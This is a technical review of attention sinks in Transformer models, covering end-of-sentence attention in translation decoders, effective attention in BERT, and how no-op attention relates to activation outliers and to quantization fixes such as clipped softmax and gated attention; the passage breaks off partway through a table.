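Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, propose that the decoder uses attention to uninformative source tokens to control how much it relies on the source versus the target prefix. They trained models of the same design on the same data and examined two such tokens, the end-of-sentence token and the final full stop. In the best layer, links to these two tokens account for 60.6% of errors in alignment with the output word and 38.7% with the input word.

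#### Vectors of almost zero length

The end-of-sentence token has a value vector of almost zero length in every plotted head. The token with the near-zero vector varies across the five seeds, and in one model it is the final full stop. Training apparently needs some token with a near-zero vector, and it can be either of these two.

Clark and colleagues suggested that BERT's heads attend to [SEP] partly because pre-training never masks it. Translation models show the same behaviour, although their training has no comparable masking of source words. A token's presence in nearly every source sentence seems to be enough for heads to attend to it.

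If the end-of-sentence token has a vector of length zero, attention to it adds nothing to the head's output and only scales down what the head takes from the other source tokens, as in the three-token example. A near-zero vector is therefore stronger evidence of this effect than the shorter-than-average vectors in BERT.

#### Which words need the source

To measure how much a prediction depends on each text, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added random noise to the input vectors of the source words, with a standard deviation of 1% of each vector's length, and left the target prefix alone. They ran the model on *N* noisy copies and took the variance of the probability it gave to the next word:

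$$C_S(y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(P(y_t \mid \mathbf{y}_{<t}, \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{n}) - \bar{P}\right)^2$$

Here $y_t$ is the next word, $\mathbf{y}_{<t}$ the target prefix, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{n}$ the *n*-th noisy source sentence and $\bar{P}$ the average probability over all the noisy copies. A large variance means the prediction depends heavily on the source. Adding noise to the prefix instead gives the prefix's contribution.

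The opening of a speech illustrates the result. The speaker greets the "ladies and gentlemen" present, then wants to "begin by thanking Mr Burtone for his report". The word "gentlemen" depends largely on the prefix, particularly on "ladies", and "by" depends mostly on the prefix, particularly on "begin". The tokenizer splits the rare name "Burtone" into three pieces. The first depends almost entirely on the source, and the later ones also depend on the pieces before them.

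Words that depend on the prefix, such as "and" and "gentlemen", also attend heavily to the uninformative final tokens, and the cross-attention output vector is short at those same steps. The BERT experiments lack this comparison because they pooled all attending words. But Ferrando and Costa-jussà show the output lengths and the noise measurements only for this one sentence, so the evidence across the test set is less direct.

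For the whole test set, they counted how often words of each type give more than half of their attention to the final tokens:

| Type of word | Share attending mainly to the final tokens |
|---|---|
| Prepositions and postpositions | 49.1% |
| Particles | 33.9% |
| Subordinating conjunctions | 30.7% |
| Nouns | 24.0% |
| Verbs | 12.4% |
| Determiners | 9.4% |
| Numerals | 6.8% |
| Auxiliary verbs | 4.5% |

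Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that function words are more likely to attend to the final tokens, but determiners and auxiliary verbs, which are also function words, rank near the bottom, well below nouns. A word's predictability from the prefix probably matters more than whether it is a function word. For example, "for" is easy to predict after "thanking Mr Burtone", but a number has to come from the source sentence.

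"Gentlemen" also shows how attention to the end-of-sentence token differs from a link to the empty word. A statistical aligner links a word to the empty word when it has no match in the other sentence. An annotator would probably link "gentlemen" to "Kollegen" in the German sentence, but the decoder can predict it from "ladies and". The decoder seems to attend to the end-of-sentence token when it doesn't need the matching word.

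The weights support this distinction. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the weights on the final tokens to zero and picked the source word with the highest remaining weight, the alignment error rate (AER) fell from 29.8 to 23.5 with the input word and from 47.7 to 39.3 with the output word. If the decoder attended to the final tokens only when a word had no counterpart, zeroing those weights would have added wrong links and raised the AER. The highest remaining weight is often on the right word, although the head takes little from it.

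### Does the balance really shift?

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, tested the idea on 1,000 sentences. They extended their distance-based measure to the decoder to compare the contributions of the source tokens with that of the residual connection, which carries information from the target prefix. The measure assigns almost no contribution to the end-of-sentence token. In almost every layer, and most clearly in the last ones, the attention weight on this token correlates strongly with the contribution of the residual connection. They take this to show that the final tokens serve to skip the source.

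Much of this correlation follows from the arithmetic. For example, if the source tokens contribute a vector of length 2 when the end-of-sentence token gets no weight, and the residual has length 3, the source accounts for 40% of the combined length. Moving half of the weight to an end-of-sentence token with a zero vector lowers the source's share to 25%, and a weight of 0.9 lowers it to about 6%. Any model with such a token would show a similar correlation. The result confirms that weight on the token changes the balance, but not that training produced the pattern for that purpose.

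A more convincing test would stop the decoder from attending to the final tokens while it translates and then check which words it gets wrong. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's alignment experiment does not do this, because it sets weights to zero only when reading the alignments.

#### Hallucinated translations

A decoder that relies too much on the prefix should produce fluent text unrelated to the source, which researchers call a hallucination. Ferrando and colleagues provoked hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word marker into the target prefix. They kept the cases where a translation that had matched the reference reasonably well became almost completely different from it. The source's contribution fell in these cases, as expected under the control reading.

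Yet the weight on the end-of-sentence token is a poor detector of hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues found in 2022 that the token's share of attention did not indicate hallucinations, although earlier work had expected them when attention concentrates on this token, according to *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023). The 2023 paper provoked hallucinations by altering the source sentence, for example with misspellings, and found that the source contributed slightly more to them than to the original translations.

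The two results can both be right. Disturbing the prefix may make the decoder rely more on the prefix, while a damaged source sentence can mislead a decoder that still uses it. Good translations contain many words like "gentlemen" and "for", so a high average weight on the end-of-sentence token does not by itself indicate a problem. The control reading fits individual words better than whole translations.

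### What "no-op" means in a decoder

Ferrando and Costa-jussà say their results support Clark and colleagues' no-op hypothesis. The results do support it for individual heads, because a head that attends to the final tokens adds almost nothing to the decoder's vector.

The term "no-op" accurately describes what the head adds, but it is misleading in a decoder because the attention still affects the prediction. When a head adds nothing from the source, the next word depends more on the prefix. After layer normalization, the prefix makes up nearly all of the vector passed to the next step. If the head had put its weight on a source word, the model might have predicted a different word.

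BERT has the same balance between the information a token already holds and what its neighbours could add, but it is harder to see because both come from the same text. In a translation model, they come from two different sentences, so researchers can alter each one separately.

Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, examined the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. When it translates from English into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali or Luo, 78% to 87% of the cross-attention weight goes to the end-of-sentence token and 9% to 17% goes to ordinary words. Other figures in the paper conflict with these, including a later statement that ordinary words account for 30% to 35%. Mutisya and Mugane call the token a default "no-op" target, though they measured only attention weights, not vector lengths.

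They recommend deleting the weights on markers, language tags and punctuation and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. As in the BERT studies that dropped [SEP], this helps show which word gets the most attention, but it hides how much the head draws on the source at each step.

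## Removing the part of attention that cancels out

Deleting a head's weights on marker tokens and rescaling the rest changes its output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to remove weight without changing the output at all. The method splits a head's weights into a part that cancels out when the head adds up its transformed vectors and a part that produces the output, called effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, most of the weight on [SEP] was in the part that cancels.

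### Different weights with the same output

In the three-token example, the head gives weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to the noun, the verb and [SEP], whose values are 3, 1 and 0.1, so the output is 0.48. Weights of 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60 also sum to 1 and give the same output, 0.03 + 0.39 + 0.06 = 0.48. The rest of the network receives the same number in both cases, so the output isn't enough to work out the weights.

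The same thing happens in BERT once a text is long enough. Write $\alpha_i$ for the row of *n* attention weights from token *i*, and *T* for the matrix that has the *n* transformed vectors as its rows. The head's output is then $y_i = \alpha_i T$. Adding a row of numbers *z* to the weights leaves the output unchanged if

$$zT = 0$$

The head computes each transformed vector from a value vector of 64 numbers. However long the text is, the transformed vectors therefore spread over at most 64 independent directions, so the rank of *T* is at most 64. The rows *z* that cancel form the null space of *T* (strictly, its left null space), and its dimension is

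$$n - \mathrm{rank}(T) \;\ge\; n - 64$$

In a 128-token text, there are at least 64 independent ways to change the weights from a token without changing the head's output. In a text of 64 tokens or fewer there are none, unless one transformed vector is a weighted sum of the others.

Attention weights also have to be positive and sum to 1. The sum constraint removes one dimension, leaving at least *n* − 65. Positivity doesn't reduce this further, because softmax weights are always above zero and stay positive after a small enough change in any direction. Infinitely many valid sets of weights therefore give the same output when the input has 66 or more tokens.

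Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that a head could not produce most of these alternatives. A head computes its scores from queries and keys of 64 numbers, so the matrix of scores has a rank of at most 64. They trained a one-layer sentiment classifier and constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each review in a sample of film reviews 66 to 128 tokens long. Every set would have required scores of a higher rank. But a random search could easily miss the few alternatives that a head can produce, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still conclude that the weights are not generally unique.

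This objection matters to whether a head could have attended differently. It has little bearing on effective attention, which only requires that part of the weights cancels for the head's actual vectors. Bhardwaj and colleagues also found that the rank of *T* in their classifier equals the number of tokens up to 64 and stays at 64 for longer inputs, so the null space in their model is exactly as large as the formula's lower bound.

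### The projection

To remove the part that cancels, one projects the row of weights onto the null space, which gives the closest row that cancels completely, and subtracts the result:

$$\alpha_i^{\perp} = \alpha_i - \mathrm{Projection}_{\mathrm{null}(T)}(\alpha_i)$$

The remaining part, $\alpha_i^{\perp}$, is called effective attention. It gives the same output as the original attention, since $\alpha_i^{\perp}T = \alpha_i T$. Of all the rows that give this output, it has the smallest sum of squares. Any other such row equals effective attention plus a cancelling row at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras' theorem its sum of squares is larger.

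The standard formula for the smallest solution shows what effective attention depends on:

$$\alpha^{\perp}_{ij} = f(x_j)\,M^{+}\,y_i^{\top}, \qquad M = \sum_k f(x_k)^{\top} f(x_k)$$

The matrix *M* measures how far the transformed vectors of the text extend in each direction, and $M^{+}$ is its inverse within the directions in which they extend. In the three-token example, *M* is the single number 3² + 1² + 0.1², or 10.01. Multiplying each token's value by 0.48/10.01 gives effective weights of 0.144 for the noun, 0.048 for the verb and 0.005 for [SEP], which still produce an output of 0.48.

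The attention weights enter this formula only through the output $y_i$. The new weights 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60 give the same output as the original ones, so they have the same effective attention of 0.144, 0.048 and 0.005. With the new weights, the verb supplies 0.39 of the output and the noun 0.03, but effective attention is still three times as high for the noun as for the verb. Effective attention gives the smallest weights that would produce the head's output, and these can differ a lot from what the head took from each token.

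#### Negative weights

Effective attention weights need not sum to 1, and in the example they sum to about 0.2. They can also be negative, because the projection doesn't keep them above zero. If [SEP] has a value of −0.1 instead of 0.1, the output is 0.32 and the weight of 0.8 on [SEP] becomes an effective weight of −0.003. Brunner and colleagues considered forcing the effective weights to form a probability distribution but decided against it, because the part removed would then no longer be exactly the part that cancels. They add that the sign may carry useful information.

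Removing the part of attention that cancels out can leave weights that are not probabilities. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, consider this a defect because people find probabilities easier to interpret. They remove only the part of each row of attention weights that both cancels out and sums to zero, so the remaining weights, which they call "efficient attention", always sum to 1. They also claim to prove that these weights are never negative, but this is wrong. With values of 0, 1 and 10 and attention weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their projection gives about 0.548, 0.490 and −0.038.

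Requiring the sum to be 1 can change the result completely, as it does in the three-token example:

| Token | Attention weight | Weight × value | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noun | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.144 | 0.005 |
| verb | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.048 | 0.407 |
| [SEP] | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.588 |

Both projections give an output of 0.48. Efficient attention leaves [SEP] with more than half of the weight and the noun with almost none, even though the noun supplies most of the output. So whether [SEP] "disappears" depends on the rule for choosing among sets of weights that give the same output.

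### The [SEP] peak in BERT's middle layers

Brunner and colleagues applied effective attention to uncased BERT-base on Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia segments. Effective attention and the attention weights are identical for texts under 64 tokens. For longer texts, their correlation falls with length, as one would expect from a growing null space.

They then redrew the 2019 plot of the average weight on each type of token. With effective attention, the [SEP] peak in the middle layers and the sharp peak for full stops and commas between layers 10 and 12 both disappear, though punctuation still generally gets more weight than [CLS] or [SEP]. A second plot, which separates the attention to [SEP] by the type of token it comes from, also shows that most of this attention cancels out.

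They conclude that the [SEP] peak is irrelevant to the output in the middle layers. This is true of the part of the attention weights in the null space, but the head's attention to [SEP] can still affect the output. In the three-token example, the part that cancels is −0.044 for the noun, 0.052 for the verb and 0.795 for [SEP], and subtracting it leaves the output at 0.48. Without [SEP] in the text, the output would be 2.0. Removing the part that cancels never changes the output, so effective attention cannot show that the weight on [SEP] made the output small.

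Effective weights can be negative, so an average near zero may come from positive and negative weights that offset each other rather than from weights that are all small.

Brunner and colleagues also examined one head in layer 4 on a passage about the children of military families. Its attention weights are concentrated on [CLS], [SEP] and neighbouring words. Effective attention is more even, and the weights on [CLS] and [SEP] vanish. The largest effective weight away from the diagonal links the verb "make" with the pronoun "them", 48 tokens away. Brunner and colleagues suggest that the cancelling weights can hide meaningful links, but they rightly warn against reading much into a single example, since a map with over 100 rows and columns will nearly always contain some large number that suggests a plausible link.

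### Linear dependence and short vectors

The no-op reading requires the transformed vector of [SEP] to be short. Effective attention instead removes weight from a token when a combination of other tokens can reproduce what that token adds. The two conditions often hold together, because a little weight on other tokens is enough to reproduce a short vector. But effective attention can also keep weight on a short vector or remove weight from a long one.

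A token with a short vector keeps its weight if the vector points in a direction that no other token's vector shares. Suppose the transformed vectors are (3, 0) for the noun, (1, 0) for the verb and (0, 0.1) for [SEP]. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, [SEP] contributes a vector of length 0.08, as in the original example. But only [SEP] contributes to the second number of the output, so its effective weight stays at 0.8.

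Effective attention can reduce the weight of a token with a long transformed vector if other tokens have similar vectors. Suppose ten tokens have identical transformed vectors and the head gives one of them a weight of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. Effective attention gives all ten a weight of 0.1, including the token that supplied 91% of the output, however long its vector is.

Some loss of weight is normal in long texts. If a head puts all its weight on token *j*, the effective weight of that token is

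$$h_j = f(x_j)\,M^{+} f(x_j)^{\top}$$

These numbers lie between 0 and 1, and their sum over all the tokens of a text is the rank of *T*, which is at most 64. Clark and colleagues' segments average 122 tokens, so if a head put all its weight on one token, that token would keep at most about half of it on average. In a text of 512 tokens, it would keep at most an eighth. A lower peak alone is therefore not evidence of a no-op.

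The [SEP] peak, however, disappeared instead of shrinking by half, which suggests that [SEP] is much easier to replace than the average token. Its vectors must be short, similar to combinations of other tokens' vectors, or both. Kobayashi and colleagues found short [SEP] vectors in the same model on the same texts, so shortness is the more likely reason.

### Texts of 64 tokens or fewer

Kobayashi and colleagues criticize effective attention because it depends on the length of the text. For short texts it is identical to the attention weights, whereas their own measure, weight times vector length, differs from the weights for texts of any length. They also object that effective attention accounts only for whether a weight cancels, not for how much the head's matrices lengthen or shorten each vector.

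The length problem is serious when asking whether attention to [SEP] is a no-op. If a text has 60 tokens with linearly independent vectors, there is no null space and so nothing to subtract, and [SEP] keeps its full weight in effective attention even if its vector is a thousandth as long as the others.

A few more tokens can then change the effective weight abruptly. For example, a text might have three tokens with two-dimensional vectors, so there is one more token than there are dimensions. If the noun has the vector (3, 0), the verb (0, 1) and [SEP] (0.1, 0.1), the weight of 0.8 on [SEP] becomes an effective weight of 0.02. If the vectors had three dimensions and were linearly independent, the effective weight would be 0.8, even though the head treats [SEP] in much the same way in both cases.

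Many of the texts people give BERT are this short. Brunner and colleagues report that the sentence pairs in the development set of MRPC, one of the GLUE tasks, have between 26 and 92 tokens and average 58. For many of these pairs, effective attention should be the same as the attention weights.

### Effective attention after fine-tuning

In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) tested whether the pattern Brunner and colleagues found in a single head holds more generally. They fine-tuned BERT-base on five GLUE tasks and replaced the attention weights with effective attention at test time. This roughly doubled the running time, because the method needs a matrix decomposition for each of the 144 heads. They then sorted 1,000 attention maps into the five pattern classes with Kovaleva and colleagues' classifier. The table gives the percentage of maps in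 the vertical class (stripes) and the block class (attention within a sentence).

| Task | Vertical, attention weights | Vertical, effective attention | Block, attention weights | Block, effective attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 27.9 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 32.6 |
| MRPC | 31.8 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| QNLI | 27.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 29.3 |
| SST-2 | 17.6 | 14.6 | 38.5 | 33.8 |
| STS-B | 35.5 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 36.0 |

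The vertical class shrinks on every task, by more than half on all but SST-2, where the input is a single sentence. Sun and Marasović say this supports the hypothesis that effective attention disregards the markers. The block class grows, which they take as a sign that effective attention shows more of what the model learned for the task.

The QNLI figures for the attention weights are probably wrong. They match the RTE figures in every class except block, where they are 4.7% against 4.5%, and two different datasets are unlikely to agree this closely. The QNLI row also adds up to 100.3%, which is more than rounding can explain. The fall from 27.9% to 5.1%, the largest in the table, is therefore unreliable.

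#### Did the inputs contain padding?

The larger problem is that short texts should show no change. Programs often pad short inputs with filler tokens until all inputs have the same length. Sun and Marasović set a maximum length of 128 tokens and otherwise used the default settings of Hugging Face's library, but they do not say whether they padded. The library's example program for GLUE pads every input to the maximum length by default.

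Their results suggest that they padded their inputs. A single sentence from a film review rarely has more than 64 tokens, so without padding, effective attention should have barely changed the SST-2 maps. But the share of diagonal maps rose from 6.1% to 11.5%, much more than drawing a different sample of 1,000 maps would likely explain. On MRPC, the vertical class shrank by 59%, although many of the pairs should be too short to be affected. Their derivation also defines the length of the text as the maximum input length, whereas Brunner and colleagues use the actual number of tokens.

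Padding matters because padding tokens still have transformed vectors, even though the head gives them no weight. If the projection includes them, a 30-token sentence padded to 128 tokens has a null space of at least 64 dimensions. Effective attention can then move weight onto tokens the head is not allowed to use. If we add a padding token with a value of 1 and a weight of 0 to the three-token example, it gets an effective weight of 0.044, the same as the verb, and the noun's effective weight falls from 0.144 to 0.131.

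This could also explain part of the growth in the block class, since filler tokens that begin to receive weight would form a rectangle in the attention map. Even with ordinary attention weights, the classifier put 38.5% of the SST-2 maps in the block class, although Kovaleva and colleagues had defined that class for inputs with two sentences. The classifier evidently also puts maps in this class because of something other than attention within a sentence.

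If the inputs were padded, the table mixes two effects. Some of the weight on [SEP] disappears because other words can replace what [SEP] adds, and some because padding tokens can. Removing the padding tokens before the projection and using only texts longer than 64 tokens could separate the two effects. Without that test, Brunner and colleagues' result on long Wikipedia segments is better evidence that attention to [SEP] mostly cancels.

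### The disagreement over [CLS]

Sun and Marasović also measured how much the final [CLS] vector takes from different types of token in the last layer. [SEP] is among the top two types by attention weight on every task except QNLI. When they used effective attention instead, it dropped out of the top two on every task except SST-2, and the weight appeared to move to nouns, verbs and pronouns. Punctuation lost weight too, but [CLS] did not. They then compared the two measures for attention to [CLS] from all other tokens, in every layer, and again saw no difference.

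This contradicts the result from Brunner and colleagues, who saw the weight on [CLS] vanish in the one head they showed, and the vector-length result, in which [CLS] contributes little. Sun and Marasović point out the conflict with Kobayashi and colleagues and suggest a formal comparison of the two methods. They explain their result by saying that [SEP] is used in pre-training and [CLS] only in fine-tuning, but BERT's pre-training also uses [CLS], for next-sentence prediction.

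The way they combined weights could explain part of the contrast. When a text had several tokens of one type, they took the largest weight. A sentence pair has two [SEP] tokens, whose vectors are probably similar, and effective attention spreads weight evenly over tokens with similar vectors. If the head gives one [SEP] a weight of 0.5 and the other almost none, effective attention may give each 0.25, which halves the largest weight even if nothing cancels. This cannot happen to [CLS], or to [SEP] on SST-2, because each occurs only once per text. SST-2 is the one task on which [SEP] kept its position.

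The same effect could explain the RTE example, in which effective attention highlights every mention of "antibiotics" instead of [SEP]. Repeated words tend to have similar vectors, so the projection would spread weight over all the mentions even if the head attended mainly to one.

In the plots of attention from all other tokens, the colours run from 0 to 1 for attention weights, but from the smallest to the largest effective weight in each task for effective attention. The same shade can therefore stand for different amounts, so [CLS] may have lost some of its weight even if its two plots look similar. The plots for [CLS] and [SEP] do share a scale within each task, so it is still informative that [SEP] fades and [CLS] doesn't.

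Even if [CLS] keeps its effective weight, it can contribute little, because a short vector keeps its weight if it points in a direction of its own, like the [SEP] vector (0, 0.1) above. This is plausible for [CLS], which occurs once and has its own role in pre-training. Both results would then be right, and [CLS] would add a short vector that no combination of other tokens can easily replace. The vector's length is more direct evidence of whether the attention is a no-op, because it measures how much the head adds.

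The two studies also used different models. Kobayashi and colleagues measured BERT before fine-tuning, while Sun and Marasović fine-tuned theirs on tasks in which the classifier uses only the [CLS] vector. Fine-tuning could have lengthened the transformed vectors of [CLS], most likely in the last two layers, where both kinds of attention change most. Measuring those vectors on the same texts before and after fine-tuning would show whether the studies' results for [CLS] differ because of their methods or their models.

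## Giving BERT's heads a direct way to output zero

Vector lengths, gradients and effective attention all describe a network that has finished training. For *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), Bondarenko and colleagues instead trained versions of BERT-base from scratch in which a head can bring its output close to zero without putting its weight on [SEP]. If BERT's heads attend to [SEP] because softmax offers no easier way to do nothing, the heads in these versions should attend to it less. The researchers, who work for the chip company Qualcomm, were mainly concerned with outlier activations, which make Transformers hard to run with low-precision numbers.

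### Quantization and the damage from outliers

Quantization means storing a network's numbers with few bits, often 8 instead of 32, to save memory and energy. Eight bits can represent 256 levels, and the usual method rounds each number *x* to the nearest one:

$$\hat{x} = s\cdot\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(x/s)+z,\;0,\;255\big)-z\Big)$$

Here *s* is the step between levels, *z* shifts the levels to cover the right range, and clip moves any value outside that range to the nearest end of it. The activations (the numbers the network computes from a text) at a given point in the network usually share one *s* and one *z*.

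If most activations lie between −1 and 1, a step of about 0.008 represents them well. A single activation of 60 stretches the range and raises the step to 0.24, which leaves only nine levels for the ordinary values. With an activation of 735, the step is 2.9 and every ordinary value rounds to zero. A narrower range would preserve the ordinary values but clip the outlier to the end of the range.

In *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) quantized fine-tuned BERT models to 8 bits. The average score on eight GLUE tasks fell from 83.06 to 71.03. On QNLI, which has two possible answers, accuracy fell from 91.58% to 52.32%, barely better than guessing. Quantizing only the model's parameters did no harm, so the loss came from quantizing the activations. Most of it came from the sum that follows the feed-forward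 network. When they left only that sum at full precision, QNLI accuracy was 89.73%, compared with 50.74% when they quantized all the activations.

Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, reproduced the collapse in accuracy on QNLI, from 89.66% to 54.33%. Cutting off the largest 0.1% of activations lowered accuracy further, to 50.54%, so BERT seems to use at least some of them. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Suppression*, found that the effect on accuracy depends on which values one cuts. In a RoBERTa model, they capped activations inside the feed-forward network, which reached 100, at 10. This affected about 3% of the tokens and left accuracy at 91.02%, but a lower cap reduced it to 85.93%.

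### From doing nothing to outliers

Bondarenko and colleagues explain the outliers as a side effect of the no-op:

1. To leave a token unchanged, a head puts nearly all its weight on common tokens with little content, such as [SEP], and training makes the values of those tokens small.
2. Softmax can push the other weights towards zero only through a large gap between scores.
3. The scores depend on token vectors that have passed through layer normalization, which shrinks outliers. The feed-forward network in the previous layer therefore has to output very large values for a big enough gap to remain.
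4. Because no softmax weight is ever exactly zero, the gradient never quite vanishes, and training keeps enlarging the outliers.

#### The tokens and heads involved

They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and recorded every output of the feed-forward networks in layers 10 and 11 that lay more than six standard deviations from the mean. These outliers occur in only seven of the 768 dimensions, mostly in dimensions 180 and 720. More than 97% of them belong to [SEP], full stops and commas, the same tokens that draw heavy attention.

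In Bondarenko and colleagues' example maps, head 3 puts almost all its weight on these tokens. The tokens' value vectors are small, so the head adds little, which matches the short [SEP] vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured. For some texts, the head moves part of its weight to other words and updates only some of the tokens. Bondarenko and colleagues chose head 3 because dimension 180 falls in the third block of 64. This is a weak reason, because the query, key and value matrices of every head in BERT read all 768 dimensions, so no dimension belongs to one head.

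The 2021 paper has more direct evidence on how the scores arise. For one head in layer 11 and one pair of sentences, it splits the dot product of query and key into its 64 terms and shows that a few of them produce the high scores for [SEP].

The vertical stripes disappeared in the one example where Puccetti and colleagues disabled dimensions 308 and 381. They also checked the link between outliers and attention on 1,500 Wikipedia sequences. Tokens with larger values in these dimensions tend to receive more attention, though the correlation turns negative in some of the first and last layers. For randomly chosen dimensions, the correlation is about zero.

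The two groups found partly different outliers. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, identified dimensions 308 and 381 by searching for unusually large parameters in layer normalization. These parameters affect every token, and up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values in such dimensions. Bondarenko and colleagues searched for large feed-forward network outputs, which occur mainly at delimiters. Their seven dimensions include 308 and 381, but most of their outliers are in 180 and 720. The experiment that disabled 308 and 381 therefore only partly supports the account.

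#### How large a gap softmax needs

The paper does not work out how large the gap has to be. Suppose a 128-token text has two [SEP] tokens, and all the other tokens have equal scores. The two [SEP] tokens' scores must be 8.7 higher than the rest for the pair to get 99% of the weight, and 11.0 higher for it to get 99.9%. Each further tenfold cut in the weight on the other tokens increases the required gap by only 2.3.

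A gap of 8.7 corresponds to a difference of 70 between the dot products before they are divided by 8. If all 64 pairs of numbers in the query and key contributed equally, each would have to contribute only 1.1, and the head would need no outliers. But the head also uses those numbers to tell nouns from verbs. If a single pair had to contribute the whole gap, its two numbers would each have to be about 8.4. So the no-op makes a few large values likely, but it does not require values in the hundreds.

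#### What layer normalization does to an outlier

Layer normalization explains better why the values grow so large. Suppose 767 of a token's 768 numbers have a standard deviation of 1 around zero and the remaining one has size *A*. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole vector turns *A* into roughly

$$\frac{A}{\sqrt{1+A^2/768}}$$

and shrinks all the other numbers by the same factor.

| Outlier before normalization | Outlier after normalization | Typical size of the other numbers |
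|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 20.4 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 26.7 | 0.27 |
| 700 | 27.7 | 0.04 |

As the account claims, an outlier has to be much larger before normalization than after it. But the normalized value cannot exceed about 27.7, so increasing the value before normalization beyond 100 hardly raises the score for [SEP] and mostly shrinks the rest of the vector.

That shrinking may help a head output almost nothing. A [SEP] vector dominated by one outlier has a normal length, but its values in the other dimensions are small. If a head's value matrix gives no weight to the outlier's dimension, the transformed vector will be short. This would explain why Kobayashi and colleagues found that [SEP] enters a layer with a fairly normal length and is shortened mostly inside the heads.

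*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) proposes that outliers serve a related purpose, which is to rescale the rest of the vector through normalization. In its experiments, shrinking the outliers harmed the model slightly, even after a gate on attention had removed most of the attention outliers. If so, outliers are useful for more than the no-op, and removing the need for a no-op may not remove all of them.

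BERT's layer normalization also multiplies each dimension by a learned scale. Wei and colleagues found that this scale is especially large in the outlier dimensions, such as 308. So part of the outliers' size comes from a fixed parameter rather than from the previous layer's output.

#### Whether outliers keep growing

The claim that training never stops enlarging the outliers is the least tested. The gradient stays above zero, but it shrinks as the weight on [SEP] approaches 1, as in the three-token example.

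Bondarenko and colleagues did not track the outliers during training. Puccetti and colleagues examined copies of a BERT-base model saved over 2 million training steps. The drop in accuracy from disabling the outliers grew until about 1 million steps and then varied irregularly. This drop measures how much the model relies on its outliers, not how large they are.

### Clipped softmax and gated attention

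Bondarenko and colleagues propose two independent changes to the attention formula.

#### Clipped softmax

Clipped softmax stretches the ordinary weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\alpha_{ij}+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big)$$

The constant ζ is at least 1 and γ is at most 0. With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.025, the values used for BERT, the formula becomes 1.025$\alpha_{ij}$ − 0.025. Any weight below 0.025/1.025, or 2.4%, becomes exactly zero, and the weights no longer sum to 1. A weight set to zero passes back no gradient, so training stops pushing it lower.

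Clipping lets a head output exactly zero by giving every token the same score, without attending to [SEP]. In a 128-token text, equal scores give each token a weight of 0.8%, which clipping turns into zero. This works for any text of at least 41 tokens, because equal weights then do not exceed the 2.4% limit.

#### Gated attention

Gated attention leaves softmax as it is and multiplies the head's whole output by a number between 0 and 1:

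$$y_i = \pi_i \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad \pi_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-G(x_i)}}$$

Each head has its own *G*, a very small network trained with the rest of the model. In the simplest version, *G* takes as input the head's 64-number slice of the attending token's vector, and the 144 gates together add less than 0.009% to BERT-base's parameter count.

In the formula from the three-token example, (1 − *w*)*m* + *ws*, the output is (1 − *w*)*m* if [SEP] has a value *s* of zero. A gate of 1 − *w* gives the same result without any weight on [SEP]. In the example, the output without [SEP] is 2.0, and a gate of 0.24 reduces it to the original 0.48.

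A gate cannot reach exactly zero either, but if *G* outputs −5, the gate falls to 0.7% regardless of the text's length or the other tokens' scores. If the gate also removes the outliers, the main problem was probably that softmax makes tokens compete for attention, and the lack of an exact zero mattered less.

### Training BERT with each change

Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base on books and English Wikipedia for a million steps, using 128-token texts and only the masked-word task, not next-sentence prediction. They trained each version twice, then converted it to 8 bits without further training. The table shows the averages for each method's best settings.

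| | Standard softmax | Clipped softmax | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity before quantization | 4.49 | 4.39 | 4.45 |
| Perplexity at 8 bits | 1,294 | 4.52 | 4.65 |
| Largest activation in the attention layers' outputs | 735 | 21.5 | 39.2 |
| Kurtosis of those outputs | 3,076 | 80 | 201 |
| Attention maps (examples only) | No-op through heavy weight on tokens with small values | Small weights more spread out, large ones closer to 1 | Softmax weights clearly different, with the gate scaling the update |

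A perplexity of 4.49 means the model is about as uncertain about a masked word as it would be choosing among 4.5 equally likely words. Kurtosis measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values, and is 3 for a normal distribution.

Changing only the attention formula made the largest activations about 19 times smaller with gates and 34 times smaller with clipping, and the model predicted words at least as well. This is the strongest evidence that these outliers come from the way softmax attention works. The two changes act at different points in the head, so the effect is less likely to be specific to one formula.

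In a control, setting ζ to 1.03 and γ to 0 let the weights reach exactly 1 but not 0. The outliers stayed as large as before (741), and the 8-bit perplexity was 1,469. So to remove the outliers, a change to softmax has to let small weights become zero.

The size of the outliers also depends on where the cut-off lies:

| γ | Weights below this become zero | Largest activation | Perplexity at 8 bits |
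|---|---|---|---|
| −0.005 | 0.5% | 407 | 75.3 |
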